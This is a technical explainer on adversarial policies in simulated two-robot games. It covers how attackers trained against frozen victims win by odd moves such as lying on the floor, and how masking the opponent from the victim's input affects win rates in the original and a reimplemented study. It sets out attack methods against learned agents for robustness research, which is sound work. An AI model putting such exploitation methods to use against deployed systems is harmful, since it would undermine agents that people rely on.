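# Hiding the opponent from a game-playing agent as a defense against adversarial policies

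## The robot games and the attack

In reinforcement learning, an adversarial policy is the behavior of an opponent trained to defeat one particular agent, using only moves that the game allows. The weights of the agent under attack, called the victim, are the numbers in its neural network that determine its behavior, and they stay fixed while the attacker learns. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained such attackers for simulated robot games and found that some win most of their matches while lying on the floor. They also tried hiding the opponent's body from the victim. In one of the games, the victim then almost stopped losing to the attacker, but it lost far more often than before to opponents that played properly.

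Earlier attacks on game-playing agents tampered with their input. MIT Technology Review's *Reinforcement-learning AIs are vulnerable to a new kind of attack* (2020) describes one from 2017, in which Sandy Huang and colleagues made an agent lose at the video game Pong by adding a single pixel to the frames it received. Adam Gleave said in a podcast interview with Daniel Filan that someone with that much control over a robot's sensors has easier ways to break the robot. An adversarial policy doesn't need this access, because the attacker joins the game as a player and changes what the victim sees only by moving its own body. Its movements must stay within the limits of the physics simulator, where joints bend only so far and two limbs cannot occupy the same space.

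*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) credits Gleave and colleagues with introducing the idea. Behzadan and Munir had already pitted self-driving cars against a hostile car, but driving is partly cooperative, and in a cooperative game the best possible policy may still be open to sabotage. Gleave and colleagues therefore chose zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Gleave (2020) points out in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* that a victim playing its part of a Nash equilibrium in such a game would not be exploitable. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain by changing only its own. If a specially trained opponent does better against the victim than the victim's old training partner did, the victim and that partner had not reached an equilibrium.

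### Policies, observations and self-play

A policy is a rule that turns an agent's observations into actions, usually by way of probabilities. For these robots, observations and actions are both lists of numbers. The humanoid robot has 17 motorized joints. Gymnasium's *Humanoid*, the documentation of the standard one-robot version, lists three in the abdomen, three at each hip, one at each knee, two at each shoulder and one at each elbow. An action is a list of 17 torques, one for each joint. The policy network computes an average for each torque, and the program draws the actual value from a bell curve around that average, so the same situation can lead to slightly different movements.

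The observation vector is the list of numbers that the network receives at each time step. Each agent observes the positions and velocities of its own joints and the contact forces on its own body, but only the joint positions of its opponent. For a humanoid opponent, this part of the vector has 24 entries, which matches the full position list of Gymnasium's humanoid: three coordinates for the torso, four numbers for its orientation and 17 joint angles. For the four-legged "ant" robot, it has 15 entries.

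Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, built the games and trained the victims. They describe the opponent's position as relative to the observing robot, and they add some observations for particular games. The soccer players observe the ball's position relative to themselves and to the goal. The wrestlers observe the time remaining and every wrestler's distance from the edge of the ring.

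Both the victims and the later attackers learned by Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The agent plays a batch of games, and the algorithm estimates for each action how much better things went than the agent could expect from that position. This estimate is the advantage, $\hat A_t$. PPO then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, in small steps. If $l_t$ is the new probability of an action divided by its old probability, the algorithm maximizes

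$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(l_t \hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(l_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\right)\right].$$

Both studies set $\epsilon = 0.2$, so moving a probability more than 20% from its old value in one round of updates does not improve the training objective any further.

The victims learned through self-play, in which agents train against copies or earlier versions of one another. Bansal and colleagues found that if each agent always met the newest version of its opponent, one side pulled ahead early and the other never recovered, so they had each agent play randomly chosen old versions of its opponent instead. Most of the training rewarded agents only at the end of a match, typically with +1,000 for a win and −1,000 for a loss. A beginner that cannot stand up will never win by luck, so for the first 10–15% of training the agents also earned a reward at every step for things like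 staying upright and moving forward.

Bansal and colleagues noticed that agents trained this way for very long adapted too closely to the opponent they had, and then did poorly against opponents from other training runs. Training a pool of policies against each other helped the humanoid wrestlers but made little difference to the ants. Still, the victims that Gleave and colleagues attacked could beat a range of unfamiliar opponents.

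### The four games

All the games run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with one robot on each side. Gleave and colleagues took the trained agents that Bansal's team had released and used these rules:

| Game | Robots | Victim's task | The opponent wins if | Trained victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | Humanoids | Run across a finish line | The runner never reaches the line | 1 |
| Kick and Defend | Humanoids | Kick a ball between the goalposts | No goal goes in and the goalie stays within 3 units of the goal | 3 |
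| Sumo Humans | Humanoids | Outlast the opponent in a round ring | It is still standing after the victim has fallen | 3 |
| Sumo Ants | Ants | Outlast the opponent in a round ring | It is still standing after the victim has fallen | 4 |

The runner in You Shall Not Pass has a network without memory, so it reacts only to the current observation. The victims in the other three games have recurrent networks, which carry information from one time step to the next. A Sumo match that runs out of time is a draw, so the opponent's win rate can fall without the victim winning more.

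The victims trained under different rules. In the original You Shall Not Pass, a blocker that stopped the runner earned +1,000 if it was standing at the end and 0 if it was not. The original goalie earned an extra 500 if it was still standing after a successful defense, and another 500 for touching the ball. In the original Sumo, a wrestler that fell before its opponent had touched it caused a draw, which gave both sides -1,000. Gleave and colleagues openly changed that last rule to allow attacks that work without contact. All three differences favor an opponent that wins from the floor or from a distance. They do not make the comparison unfair to the victim, whose training reward was just as bad when it failed to cross the line or fell over untouched. But they suggest why self-play might have left a gap. The training partners had little to gain from the kind of behavior the attackers later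 found, so the victims probably met few skilled examples of it.

Researchers still use these games. *PolicyGuard* (2026), a paper on agents with hidden malicious triggers, includes You Shall Not Pass and Sumo among its test cases.

### From two players to one

A two-player Markov game is a standard model of two agents acting in the same world over a series of time steps. Writing $\alpha$ for the adversary and $\nu$ for the victim, Gleave and colleagues define it as

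$$M = (S, (A_\alpha, A_\nu), T, (R_\alpha, R_\nu)).$$

Here $S$ is the set of possible states of the world, $A_\alpha$ and $A_\nu$ are the sets of actions available to the two players, and $T(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu)$ gives the probabilities of the next state after both players act. Each player $i$ has a reward function $R_i(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu, s')$, where $s'$ is the next state.

In general this is hard to solve, because the best thing for one player to do depends on what the other does, and both are changing. Now hold the victim's policy $\pi_\nu$ fixed. In state $s$ the attacker picks an action $a_\alpha$. The victim's network, which no longer learns, produces an action $a_\nu$ with probabilities that depend only on the situation. The simulator combines the two and computes the next state. For the attacker, the victim has become part of the scenery, as lawful as gravity. The transition and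 reward functions of the attacker's own problem are

$$T_\alpha(s, a_\alpha) = T(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu), \qquad R'_\alpha(s, a_\alpha, s') = R_\alpha(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu, s'), \qquad a_\nu \sim \pi_\nu(\cdot \mid s).$$

The last expression means that the victim's action is a random draw from its policy. If one averages over those draws, the victim's action disappears from the transition probabilities altogether:

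$$P_\alpha(s' \mid s, a_\alpha) = \sum_{a_\nu} \pi_\nu(a_\nu \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a_\alpha, a_\nu),$$

with an integral in place of the sum when actions are continuous, as torques are. What remains is a Markov decision process, the ordinary one-player problem $M_\alpha = (S, A_\alpha, T_\alpha, R'_\alpha)$ for which reinforcement learning algorithms exist. The attacker looks for the policy with the largest expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t R'_\alpha$, where the discount factor $\gamma = 0.99$ makes later rewards count slightly less. If the victim has a memory, its contents have to count as part of the state for the reduction to be exact.

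Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, prove the same point, that once one player's policy is fixed, the game's transitions depend only on the other player's policy. They also object that many supposedly zero-sum games are not strictly zero-sum. In the games of Bansal and colleagues, a draw could penalize both players, so an attacker that only maximizes its own reward is not guaranteed to minimize the victim's.

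Reducing the two-player game to a one-player game takes a few lines of code. *Adversarial Agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, a later reimplementation of the attack, wraps the game in a function that accepts the attacker's action, computes the frozen victim's action, passes both to the simulator and returns only the attacker's observation and reward. Any one-player learning algorithm can then train the attacker.

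The formulas above let the victim act on the full state $s$, but in the games it acts on its observation vector. Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, write the same set-up with a separate observation for each player, so that $a_\nu \sim \pi_\nu(\cdot \mid o_\nu)$. This version is more useful for thinking about a blinded victim because it separates two ways the attacker's body can affect the match. Through the physical route, it can push the victim or block the ball, which happens inside $T$. Through the observation route, it can change $o_\nu$ and therefore the victim's next action. Hiding the opponent closes only the observation route.

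### What the attackers learned

Gleave and colleagues gave their attackers unlimited play against the victim but no view of its weights or internal activity. They defended the assumption of a fixed victim by arguing that developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then freeze it. In the interview with Filan, Gleave admitted some sympathy for the victim. He said that if someone could wipe his memory after every game of chess and keep playing him, they would probably find a move to which he reliably gave a very stupid reply.

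The victims had trained for between 680 and 1,360 million time steps. Each attacker trained for 20 million, or 1.5% to 3% as many, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. Its only reward came at the end of the match, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw. The team ran the training five times per victim, with different random seeds, and kept the best attacker. The five runs total 100 million steps, at most about 15% of the victim's own training, not counting a search over 100 combinations of training settings. The same procedure can also estimate an agent's exploitability, meaning how badly it does against its worst-case opponent. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports training a PPO opponent against frozen agents for the fighting game Street Fighter and using the opponent's success rate as the estimate. This figure is a lower bound, since a better attacker might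 exist.

The clearest result comes from You Shall Not Pass. An ordinary blocker, trained through self-play, beats the runner in 47% of matches. The adversarial blocker wins 86% without ever standing up. Weights & Biases' *Adversarial Policies in Multi-Agent Settings* describes match videos in which it curls into a ball on the ground and the runner often stumbles and falls. According to Gleave, the blocker does not touch the runner.

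In Kick and Defend the attacker plays the goalie, which drops to the ground and wriggles its limbs. MIT Technology Review describes a match in which the kicker does a sideways dance, stamps its feet, waves an arm and falls over. In other matches the kicker runs out of time or misses the ball. Slides by Gleave and colleagues give a win rate of 93% for the adversarial goalie and 80% for an ordinary one. The gain is much smaller than in You Shall Not Pass, partly because the ordinary goalie already won most of the time. In early experiments the team tried the kicker as attacker, with less success. Gleave told Filan this was because a goalie wins by default if the kicker malfunctions, whereas an adversarial kicker would have to make the goalie fail and then score.

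A wrestler cannot use the floor in this way, because falling loses the match. The adversarial wrestler in Sumo Humans kneels in a stable position at the center of the ring. One of the three victims falls over in 88% of matches while trying to tackle it. The attacker wins 62% and 45% of matches against the other two, less often than the ordinary opponents do. The attack does poorly in Sumo Ants, where the attackers in the later reimplementation hardly move and seem to stall the victim. Gleave and colleagues attribute the difference between the two Sumo games to the number of observation entries that the attacker controls, 15 for an ant and 24 for a humanoid. Gleave conceded to Filan that other differences confound this comparison, because an ant has four legs and a low center of mass, which make it harder to topple regardless of what it sees.

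A humanoid sprawled on the ground is an unusual sight for any of these victims, and perhaps any unusual sight would make them lose. To test this, Gleave and colleagues added two baseline opponents that had learned nothing about the victim. The random opponent picks its torques at random at every step, and to a human eye it looks much like the attacker. The motionless opponent applies no torque.

From here on, win rates are the share of matches that the victim's opponent wins, unless the text says otherwise. Gleave and colleagues measured each pairing over 1,000 matches. They report a win rate of 86% in some passages and 87% in another for the adversarial blocker, and 47% or 48% for the ordinary blocker. The standard errors are about 1.1 and 1.6 percentage points, respectively, so these one-point differences are within sampling error.

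## How the opponent was hidden and what happened

To test whether the attackers win by physically obstructing the victim or through what it sees, Gleave and colleagues built a "masked" victim, which is the same trained victim with a constant in place of the opponent's body in its input at every time step. The masked victim should keep losing if the attacker wins by obstruction, but recover if the attacker wins through what the victim sees.

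### Replacing part of the observation

A diagram in the slides by Gleave and colleagues shows two streams of numbers going into the masked victim. The first describes the victim's own body and reaches the network untouched. The second gives the opponent's position, and here a static value takes over. Some of the games add further entries, such as the position of the ball, so it helps to write the victim's observation in three parts:

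$$o_\nu = (o_{\text{self}},\ o_{\text{opp}},\ o_{\text{rest}}).$$

At each time step of a match, the following happens:

1. The simulator produces the true observation $o_\nu$.
2. The program overwrites $o_{\text{opp}}$ with $c$, a list of the same length that describes an opponent in a typical starting position.
3. The victim's original network receives the altered vector and computes torques from it in the usual way.
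4. The simulator applies these torques to the real situation, in which the opponent is wherever it actually is.

As a formula, the masked victim's policy is

$$\pi_{\text{masked}}(a_\nu \mid o_\nu) = \pi_\nu(a_\nu \mid o_{\text{self}},\ c,\ o_{\text{rest}}).$$

The true $o_{\text{opp}}$ does not appear on the right-hand side, so two situations that differ only in the opponent's pose give the masked victim identical action probabilities. The opponent can still influence the victim through physical contact, because $o_{\text{self}}$ includes the contact forces when they collide.

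Take a made-up game in which the observation has only seven numbers. The first three are the victim's knee angle, its forward speed and the force on its foot. The next three are the opponent's distance, the height of its torso and its hip angle. The last is the time remaining. At the start of a match the opponent typically stands upright three units away, so $c = (3.0,\ 1.4,\ 0.0)$. Some way into the match, the opponent is lying on the ground nearby with its legs folded. Masking changes the vector like this:

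$$(0.4,\ 1.2,\ 0.9,\ \underbrace{1.1,\ 0.2,\ 1.9}_{\text{true opponent}},\ 0.7) \ \longrightarrow\ (0.4,\ 1.2,\ 0.9,\ \underbrace{3.0,\ 1.4,\ 0.0}_{c},\ 0.7).$$

The network now responds as if the opponent were upright and three units away. If the real opponent kicks a leg into the air, the change in its hip angle does not appear in the masked vector.

Zeros would have been simpler to program. Gleave and colleagues do not explain why they chose a typical value instead, but the later reimplementation, *Adversarial Agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, froze the values from the start of the match "so that they stay natural, unlike setting them to 0". A zero in this vector is a measurement, not a marker for missing data, and a list of zeros would describe an opponent that cannot exist. If the 24 entries for a humanoid opponent follow the robot's standard position list, four of them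 encode the torso's orientation as a quaternion. The squares of those four numbers must add up to 1, so four zeros do not encode any orientation. Zeros for the torso's coordinates would put it at floor level in the middle of the arena or, if the coordinates are relative to the victim, inside the victim's own torso. If the runner had then fallen over, it would have been unclear whether the missing information or the impossible input was the cause.

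A typical starting position avoids this problem only for a single time step. Over a whole match, the masked victim sees an opponent that never moves a joint, which it is very unlikely to have met in self-play. The runner in You Shall Not Pass cannot react to this strange sequence as a whole because it has no memory. In the other games, the constant also feeds into the victim's memory at every step.

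It is also unclear what stayed constant. The opponent's position is measured relative to the victim, so if the numbers in $c$ never change, the imaginary opponent stays the same distance away however far the victim runs. Alternatively, the imaginary opponent could stay at its starting place in the arena, with its relative position recalculated as the victim moves. Gleave and colleagues write of a static value, which suggests constant numbers, but according to the reimplementation, the original program updates the relative position. Both versions hide the real opponent but give the network different inputs, which matters for attempts to repeat the result.

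Masking may not have removed all information about the opponent in Sumo either. Gleave and colleagues mention replacing only the opponent's position. If they did not also replace the opponent's distance from the edge of the ring, a masked wrestler still had a rough indication of where its opponent was.

Neither side trained again for the test. Gleave told Filan that the team did not "change any of the policy weights", so the masked victim had no chance to learn to play without seeing its opponent. The attacker had learned to beat the seeing victim, and it still had a full view of the match. Any change in the results must therefore come from the altered input and its effect on how the matches unfold. Because the attacker did not retrain, the test does not show how well an attacker trained against the masked victim would do.

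### Results in You Shall Not Pass

The table gives the opponent's win rate in each of the four pairings, with 1,000 matches per pairing:

| Opponent | Seeing victim | Masked victim |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary blocker | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial blocker | 86% | 1% |

Masking lowered the runner's win rate against the ordinary blocker by 31 percentage points and raised it against the attacker by 85 points. The standard errors of these differences are about 2 points and 1 point respectively, so chance in the sampling of matches cannot explain either. However, all 4,000 matches involve the same trained runner, ordinary blocker and attacker, so the standard errors apply only to these networks. A runner trained from a different random seed could fare differently.

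In the slides, the two players' win rates add up to 100% in all four pairings, so the results show no ties. When the attacker's win rate fell to 1%, the masked runner therefore crossed the line in the other 99% of matches.

The random and motionless opponents each win less than 1% of the time against the runner that can see them. When the runner can't see the attacker, the attacker does about as well as these untrained opponents.

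The 78% is harder to interpret because it measures how a network that learned to rely on seeing its opponent performs when that view is suddenly masked. The masked runner's input wrongly shows the blocker still standing in its starting position, and no entry marks this position as invalid. A runner trained from the beginning without any view of its opponent might have learned a more cautious gait or an unpredictable path, and might have lost less often.

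Gleave and colleagues also found a cycle in the table. The masked runner beats the attacker, the attacker beats the seeing runner, the seeing runner beats the ordinary blocker, and the ordinary blocker beats the masked runner. The researchers had expected these games to be transitive, meaning that one could rank the policies so that each beats those below it, much as professional sumo wrestlers reliably beat amateurs.

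Three of these four results are lopsided, but the seeing runner beats the ordinary blocker only 53% to 47%, which is less than two standard errors from an even match. If the ordinary blocker were actually slightly better, there would be no cycle, and the four policies could be ranked from strongest to weakest as ordinary blocker, masked runner, attacker, seeing runner. Either way, the seeing runner does much better than the masked runner against the ordinary blocker and much worse against the attacker, so a single number for each policy's strength could not account for all four win rates.

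### The other three games

Gleave and colleagues call the pattern particularly clear in You Shall Not Pass and say that "the trend is similar in other environments". Their text gives masked win rates only for You Shall Not Pass, which has one victim, so the word "similar" summarizes the results for all ten victims in the other three games. The results against victims that could see the opponent at least show how much masking could have achieved in each game.

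Masking could help less in Kick and Defend, because even random and motionless goalies win as many as 30% to 50% of their matches. A kicker that misses the goal loses even to a goalie that doesn't try to block the ball, provided the goalie stays near the goal. The adversarial goalie wins 93% of its matches against the median victim, which is the middle one when the team ordered the victims by how far the attacker outdid the ordinary opponent. Even if masking made the attacker completely harmless, its win rate would probably fall to roughly 30% to 50%, not to 1%.

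Without masking, the attack is less successful in Sumo Humans, where the attacker wins 63% of matches against the median victim and the ordinary opponent wins 71%. Masking could most help the one victim that usually falls over while trying to tackle the attacker. In Sumo Ants, the attackers win at most 12% of matches against any victim that can see them. Masking could therefore prevent very few losses to them, but it could cause many more losses to ordinary opponents.

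In Sumo, a masked wrestler may run out of time before it finds the attacker kneeling in the middle of the ring, and the match then ends in a draw. Masking can therefore reduce the victim's losses without increasing its wins. Gleave and colleagues chart opponent wins, victim wins and ties separately for every pairing, and they write in the caption to their main results chart that masking improves the victim's win rate against the attacker. They do not support this claim with figures in the text for any individual kicker or wrestler.

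In the interview with Filan, Gleave explained the result using the penalty shootout. A kicker that does not know where the goalie is can still do fairly well by kicking in a random direction, because the adversarial goalie is not trying to block the ball. Gleave described the masked victims as basically robust to the attacker. He said that against normal opponents "they do terribly because they don't see the opponent coming at them", so they cannot adapt their behavior.

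This explanation fits You Shall Not Pass even better. The runner has to reach a fixed line, and a blocker lying on the ground leaves most of the way open, so a runner that ignores it will usually get there. The kicker can also aim the ball at the goal without seeing the goalie. In Sumo, however, the victim has to outlast its opponent, usually by knocking it down, which is hard to do without knowing where it is, so a blind wrestler could at best stay upright. By Gleave's reasoning, masking should therefore help a lot in the first two games and less in Sumo.

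### A diagnostic, not a defense

The masking test appears in the part of the original paper on why adversarial policies exist. Gleave wrote in 2020 that the team created the masked victims to better understand how the attackers exploit them. In the same article, he ruled out complete blinding as a general remedy because it hurts performance against normal opponents. He proposed training the victim further against the attacker instead.

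Later presentations classify masking less consistently. The slides about the original paper label it a "Defence". A longer set of slides, *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Gleave, 2023), keeps that label but then lists masked victims under the question "Why?", along with the number of observation entries the attacker controls and the activity inside the victim's network. Gleave's dissertation, *Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2022), follows the paper, placing the masked victim in the chapter on attacking the simulated robots and defenses in a separate chapter.

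The numbers from You Shall Not Pass show how bad a bargain permanent masking would usually be. Suppose that a share $q$ of the runner's opponents are this particular attacker and the rest are ordinary blockers. Masking reduces the runner's overall losses only if

$$85q > 31(1-q), \quad \text{that is, if } q > \tfrac{31}{116} \approx 0.27.$$

The runner would do better with its view of opponents permanently blocked only if more than a quarter of them were attackers. This calculation favors masking because it assumes that the attackers keep using a policy they learned against a victim that could see them.

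## Repeating the experiment: when hiding the opponent breaks the victim

*Adversarial Agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning* repeated the masking test in all four games. The group behind it, safe-rl-team, attacked the same trained victims as Gleave and colleagues but wrote new code in the machine learning library PyTorch and trained its own attackers. In You Shall Not Pass, masking worked much as it had in the original experiment. In the other three games, most victims did worse when masked, and in Kick and Defend they could hardly beat a goalie that never moved.

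### You Shall Not Pass

The team's tables list how often the victim wins. In You Shall Not Pass, subtracting this figure from 100% gives the opponent's win rate, because that game has no draws. The subtraction does not work in Sumo, where the tables do not separate draws from losses. The results for the runner are as follows:

| Opponent | Seeing runner wins | Masked runner wins |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial blocker | 30.1% | 99.4% |
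| Ordinary blocker | 48.9% | 25.1% |
| Random blocker | 98.4% | 98.8% |
| Motionless blocker | 98.8% | 98.8% |

In the original experiment, masking raised the runner's win rate from 14% to 99% against the attacker and lowered it from 53% to 22% against the ordinary blocker. The new attacker is weaker than the original, but masking makes both nearly harmless. In both experiments, masking also lowers the runner's win rate against an ordinary blocker by more than 20 percentage points.

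The numbers in the team's text differ slightly from those in its table. In the text, the masked runner's win rate is 99.2% against the attacker, and the win rate against the ordinary blocker falls from 50.9% to 19.3%. If each figure comes from 1,000 matches, chance could easily explain the gap between the table's 48.9% and the text's 50.9%. The gap between the table's 25.1% and the text's 19.3% is about three standard errors, so those two figures probably come from different versions of the test. Both are close to the original 22%.

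### The other three games

Kick and Defend has three trained kickers. In the table below, each kicker plays the attacker trained against it, the ordinary goalie with the same number, and the two untrained goalies. Each cell gives the seeing kicker's win rate, then the masked kicker's.

| Goalie | Kicker 1 | Kicker 2 | Kicker 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 38.4% → 37.5% | 33.0% → 2.3% | 17.8% → 0.4% |
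| Ordinary | 58.1% → 4.2% | 33.4% → 27.5% | 39.0% → 32.5% |
| Random | 62.0% → 40.7% | 45.3% → 12.9% | 68.4% → 18.2% |
| Motionless | 60.4% → 0.5% | 41.4% → 0.7% | 60.8% → 1.0% |

Masking did not protect any kicker from its own attacker. The team writes that its masked victims won less than 4% of matches against every opponent, but the text again disagrees with the tables. In the full Kick and Defend table, the victim won more than 4% of matches in 13 of the 24 masked pairings.

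In the full table, the third kicker, when masked, wins 58.8% of its matches against the second attacking goalie and 0.4% against the third. When it can see, it wins about 17% against either. The gap between the masked results is surprising because a masked kicker cannot see which goalie it is facing, so it should do about equally well against both unless one of them gets in the way of the ball or the kicker much more often.

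One possible explanation is that the masks differed. The team froze the opponent's values after placing the players, and in Kick and Defend the starting positions are random. If the program kept the same frozen values for a whole batch of matches, each masked result would depend on one random starting position, and some positions might confuse the kicker much more than others. The team does not say whether it did this. But the 58.8% result shows that a masked kicker can sometimes play about as well as a seeing kicker does against a motionless goalie.

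In Sumo Ants, victims that can see their opponent win 34–44% of matches against ordinary opponents, while masked victims win 9–19%. Against the attackers, which posed little threat in this game even without masking, masking lowers the victims' win rates from 60–71% to 14–37%. Some of the lost wins may have become draws rather than losses.

The humanoid wrestlers also do worse against their own attackers when masked. Their win rates fall from 37.4% to 16.8%, from 59.8% to 9.0% and from 28.7% to 17.7%. The 37.4% figure is doubtful. The text gives the first attacker a win rate of 70%, and if that refers to matches with the wrestler it trained against, the two win rates add up to more than 100%.

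### A phantom that moves with the victim

The team blames its results on relative coordinates. Suppose the victim is at position $x_\nu(t)$ at time $t$ and the opponent is at $x_\alpha(t)$. The victim's observation contains the difference between them,

$$r(t) = x_\alpha(t) - x_\nu(t).$$

The team's mask replaces $r(t)$ with its value at the start of the match, $r(0)$. But the network learned to treat this entry as a distance from wherever the victim is now. The masked input therefore describes a phantom opponent at

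$$x_\nu(t) + r(0) = x_\alpha(0) + \big(x_\nu(t) - x_\nu(0)\big).$$

The term in large brackets is the distance the victim has traveled, so the phantom copies every step the victim takes.

Suppose a kicker starts at $(0, 0)$ and walks toward a goal line at $x = 7$, with the goalie standing just in front of it at $(6, 0)$. The table compares the team's mask with one that keeps the phantom at its starting place in the arena by recalculating the difference as $x_\alpha(0) - x_\nu(t)$.

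| Kicker's position | Frozen entry | Phantom's position | Recalculated entry | Phantom's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (6, 0) | (6, 0) | (6, 0) | (6, 0) |
| (2, 1) | (6, 0) | (8, 1) | (4, −1) | (6, 0) |
| (5, 1) | (6, 0) | (11, 1) | (1, −1) | (6, 0) |

By the last row, the frozen phantom is 4 units behind the goal line. The kicker would rarely, if ever, have met such a goalie in self-play, because Bansal and colleagues penalized any goalie that strayed more than 3 units from the goal. The rest of the kicker's input changes normally, including the ball's position relative to the kicker and to both goalposts. As the kicker approaches the ball, the goalie therefore appears to retreat at exactly the kicker's walking speed. In Sumo, a wrestler that walks toward such a phantom never reaches it and may follow it to the edge of the ring.

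The team believes the original code recalculated the position, but chose not to do the same because it considered that set-up implausible for a "black box environment", where the person building the mask can't look inside the game. That is a fair concern for a real robot, which would have to track its own movement. It matters less in an experiment, because whoever runs the simulator knows where the victim is.

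It is unconfirmed whether the original code recalculated the position, because neither publication quotes the relevant lines. If it did not, the original kickers and wrestlers faced the same moving phantom as the team's did, and something else must explain why the results differ.

The diagnosis has another weakness. The team contrasts You Shall Not Pass with games "whose observations contain positions relative to the victim", which implies that the runner's observation does not. But Bansal and colleagues list the opponent's relative position among the observations for all their robots and make no exception for You Shall Not Pass. If their description is right, the masked runner also saw a phantom blocker that moved with it, yet it won 98.8% of its matches against a motionless blocker. Perhaps a phantom that always stays the same distance ahead gives the runner no reason to dodge, so it just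 runs to the line. A kicker has to approach a ball and aim it past someone, and a wrestler has to make contact, so relative coordinates might badly hurt their play even if they are harmless to the runner.

Memory could also explain the pattern, because masking failed in exactly the three games whose victims have recurrent networks, where the frozen entry also feeds into memory. Bansal and colleagues used these networks because networks without memory had given poor results in Sumo and in Kick and Defend, so memory presumably matters in those games. Running the same masked kicker against a motionless goalie twice, once with frozen numbers and once with recalculated ones, could separate the two explanations. If the kicker recovers in the second test, the moving phantom caused the failure. If it still fails, the more likely cause is the long, unchanging view of a goalie whose joints never move.

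### Testing a mask against a harmless opponent

Masking removes information about the real opponent, and it also gives the network an input that it may be unable to handle. A motionless opponent lets us measure the second effect separately, because there is almost nothing useful to know about it. If the victim can beat a motionless opponent that it sees but not one that is masked, the mask itself has made the victim play worse.

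By this test, the mask is harmless in You Shall Not Pass, where the runner wins 98.8% of matches against the motionless blocker with or without the mask. In Kick and Defend, the mask cuts the first kicker's win rate against the motionless goalie from 60.4% to 0.5%. The same masked kicker still wins 40.7% of matches against the random goalie, but all three kickers do much worse against both untrained goalies when masked.

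A kicker that can't score against a motionless goalie would lose to almost any opponent, so its losses don't show how the attacker wins. The first kicker wins 38.4% of its matches against its attacker when it can see and 37.5% when it can't. On their own, these figures would suggest that the attacker doesn't rely on being seen and wins by physically getting in the way.

The runner's success against the attacker in You Shall Not Pass would have been convincing without the control, because a runner that wins 99.4% of its matches can obviously still run. The control also helps explain the runner's losses to the ordinary blocker. Masking doesn't affect the runner's ability to reach the line past a motionless blocker, so its win rate probably fell from 48.9% to 25.1% because it lacks information about a blocker that moves to intercept it.

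The harmless opponent must also be one that the seeing victim reliably beats. In the team's Sumo Humans results, the seeing wrestlers win only 12% to 19% of matches against a motionless opponent, and the masked wrestlers win 10% to 18%. This is probably because the original Sumo rules count a fall without contact as a draw, and a humanoid that applies no torque collapses by itself, usually before the victim reaches it. With so few wins to begin with, the test can't show whether the mask made the victim worse. Counting losses and draws separately would help, as would using an opponent that stands still without falling.

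Masking the attacker's view raises the same problem. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) reports a test in which the researchers replaced each attacker's view of the victim with zeros. In You Shall Not Pass, the ordinary blocker's win rate fell from 38% to 1%, while the win rate of an attacker trained with the original method fell only from 56% to 48%. That attacker evidently has little need to see the runner. The ordinary blocker's drop is harder to interpret. It may have lost because it couldn't see the runner to intercept it, or because it could no longer stand up, since motionless blockers also win about 1% of the time. A simple control would be to check whether the blinded blocker stays on its feet.

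The same paper shows why draws should be reported separately. In Sumo Humans, zeroing the view of the attacker trained with the original method cut the attacker's wins from 22% to 0%, but raised its combined wins and draws from 61% to 83%. Its losses therefore fell from 39% to 17%, which the win rate alone does not show.

### How strong was the attack to begin with?

The benefit of masking also depends on how often the attacker wins against a victim that can see, and this figure varies a great deal between studies. Wu, Guo and colleagues, in *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), ran the original attack in You Shall Not Pass from eight randomly chosen initial states. On average, the attackers' win rate leveled off just above 50%. *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy* (2023) gives 59% for its own run of the original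 method. The published win rates for attackers trained this way are:

| Source | Attacker's win rate against the seeing runner |
|---|---|
| Gleave and colleagues | 86% |
| *Adversarial Agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning* | 70% |
| *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy* | 59% |
| *Imitating Opponent to Win* | 56% |
| Wu and colleagues | Just above 50% |

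Wu and colleagues attribute the gap to the choice of initial states, to which reinforcement learning is known to be sensitive. The figures also measure different things, because Gleave and colleagues kept the best of five attackers, while Wu and colleagues averaged over eight. The best attacker is the right one for estimating the runner's exploitability, but the average better indicates what to expect from training a single attacker.

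Selection probably doesn't explain the whole gap. If win rates across training runs followed a bell curve, the best of five would on average be about 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. Getting from 50% to 86% this way would require a standard deviation of about 31 percentage points.

Some of the difference must come from the set-up, because the results also differ for a match-up that involves no new training, the released ordinary blocker against the released runner. The blocker wins 47% of these matches in Gleave and colleagues' study, 51% in the safe-rl-team's table and 38% in *Imitating Opponent to Win*. With 1,000 matches each, the gap between 47% and 38% is about four standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Differences in the simulator, the rules or the way the program runs the old networks could all contribute. Comparing each attacker with the ordinary blocker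 from the same study is therefore safer. The attacker's advantage is 39 percentage points in the original experiment, 19 in the safe-rl-team's and 18 in *Imitating Opponent to Win*.

The original training method doesn't reliably find the runner's weakness, so its weaker results don't mean that the runner is safer than it seemed. *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy* also tested a method that rewards the attacker for exploring unfamiliar situations, and this attacker won 84% of its matches in the same game.

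Permanent masking is less worthwhile when the attacker is weaker. With the original figures, masking helped the runner overall if more than 27% of its opponents were attackers. The safe-rl-team's table gives almost the same threshold, 26%, because masking both helps less and harms less there. But suppose the attacker wins only 50% of matches against the unmasked runner, as in the average run by Wu and colleagues. If masking still cuts this to 1%, and the runner still does 31 points worse against ordinary blockers, as in the original figures, the threshold rises to $31/(31+49)$, or about 39%.

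## Whether the attack works through sight or through contact

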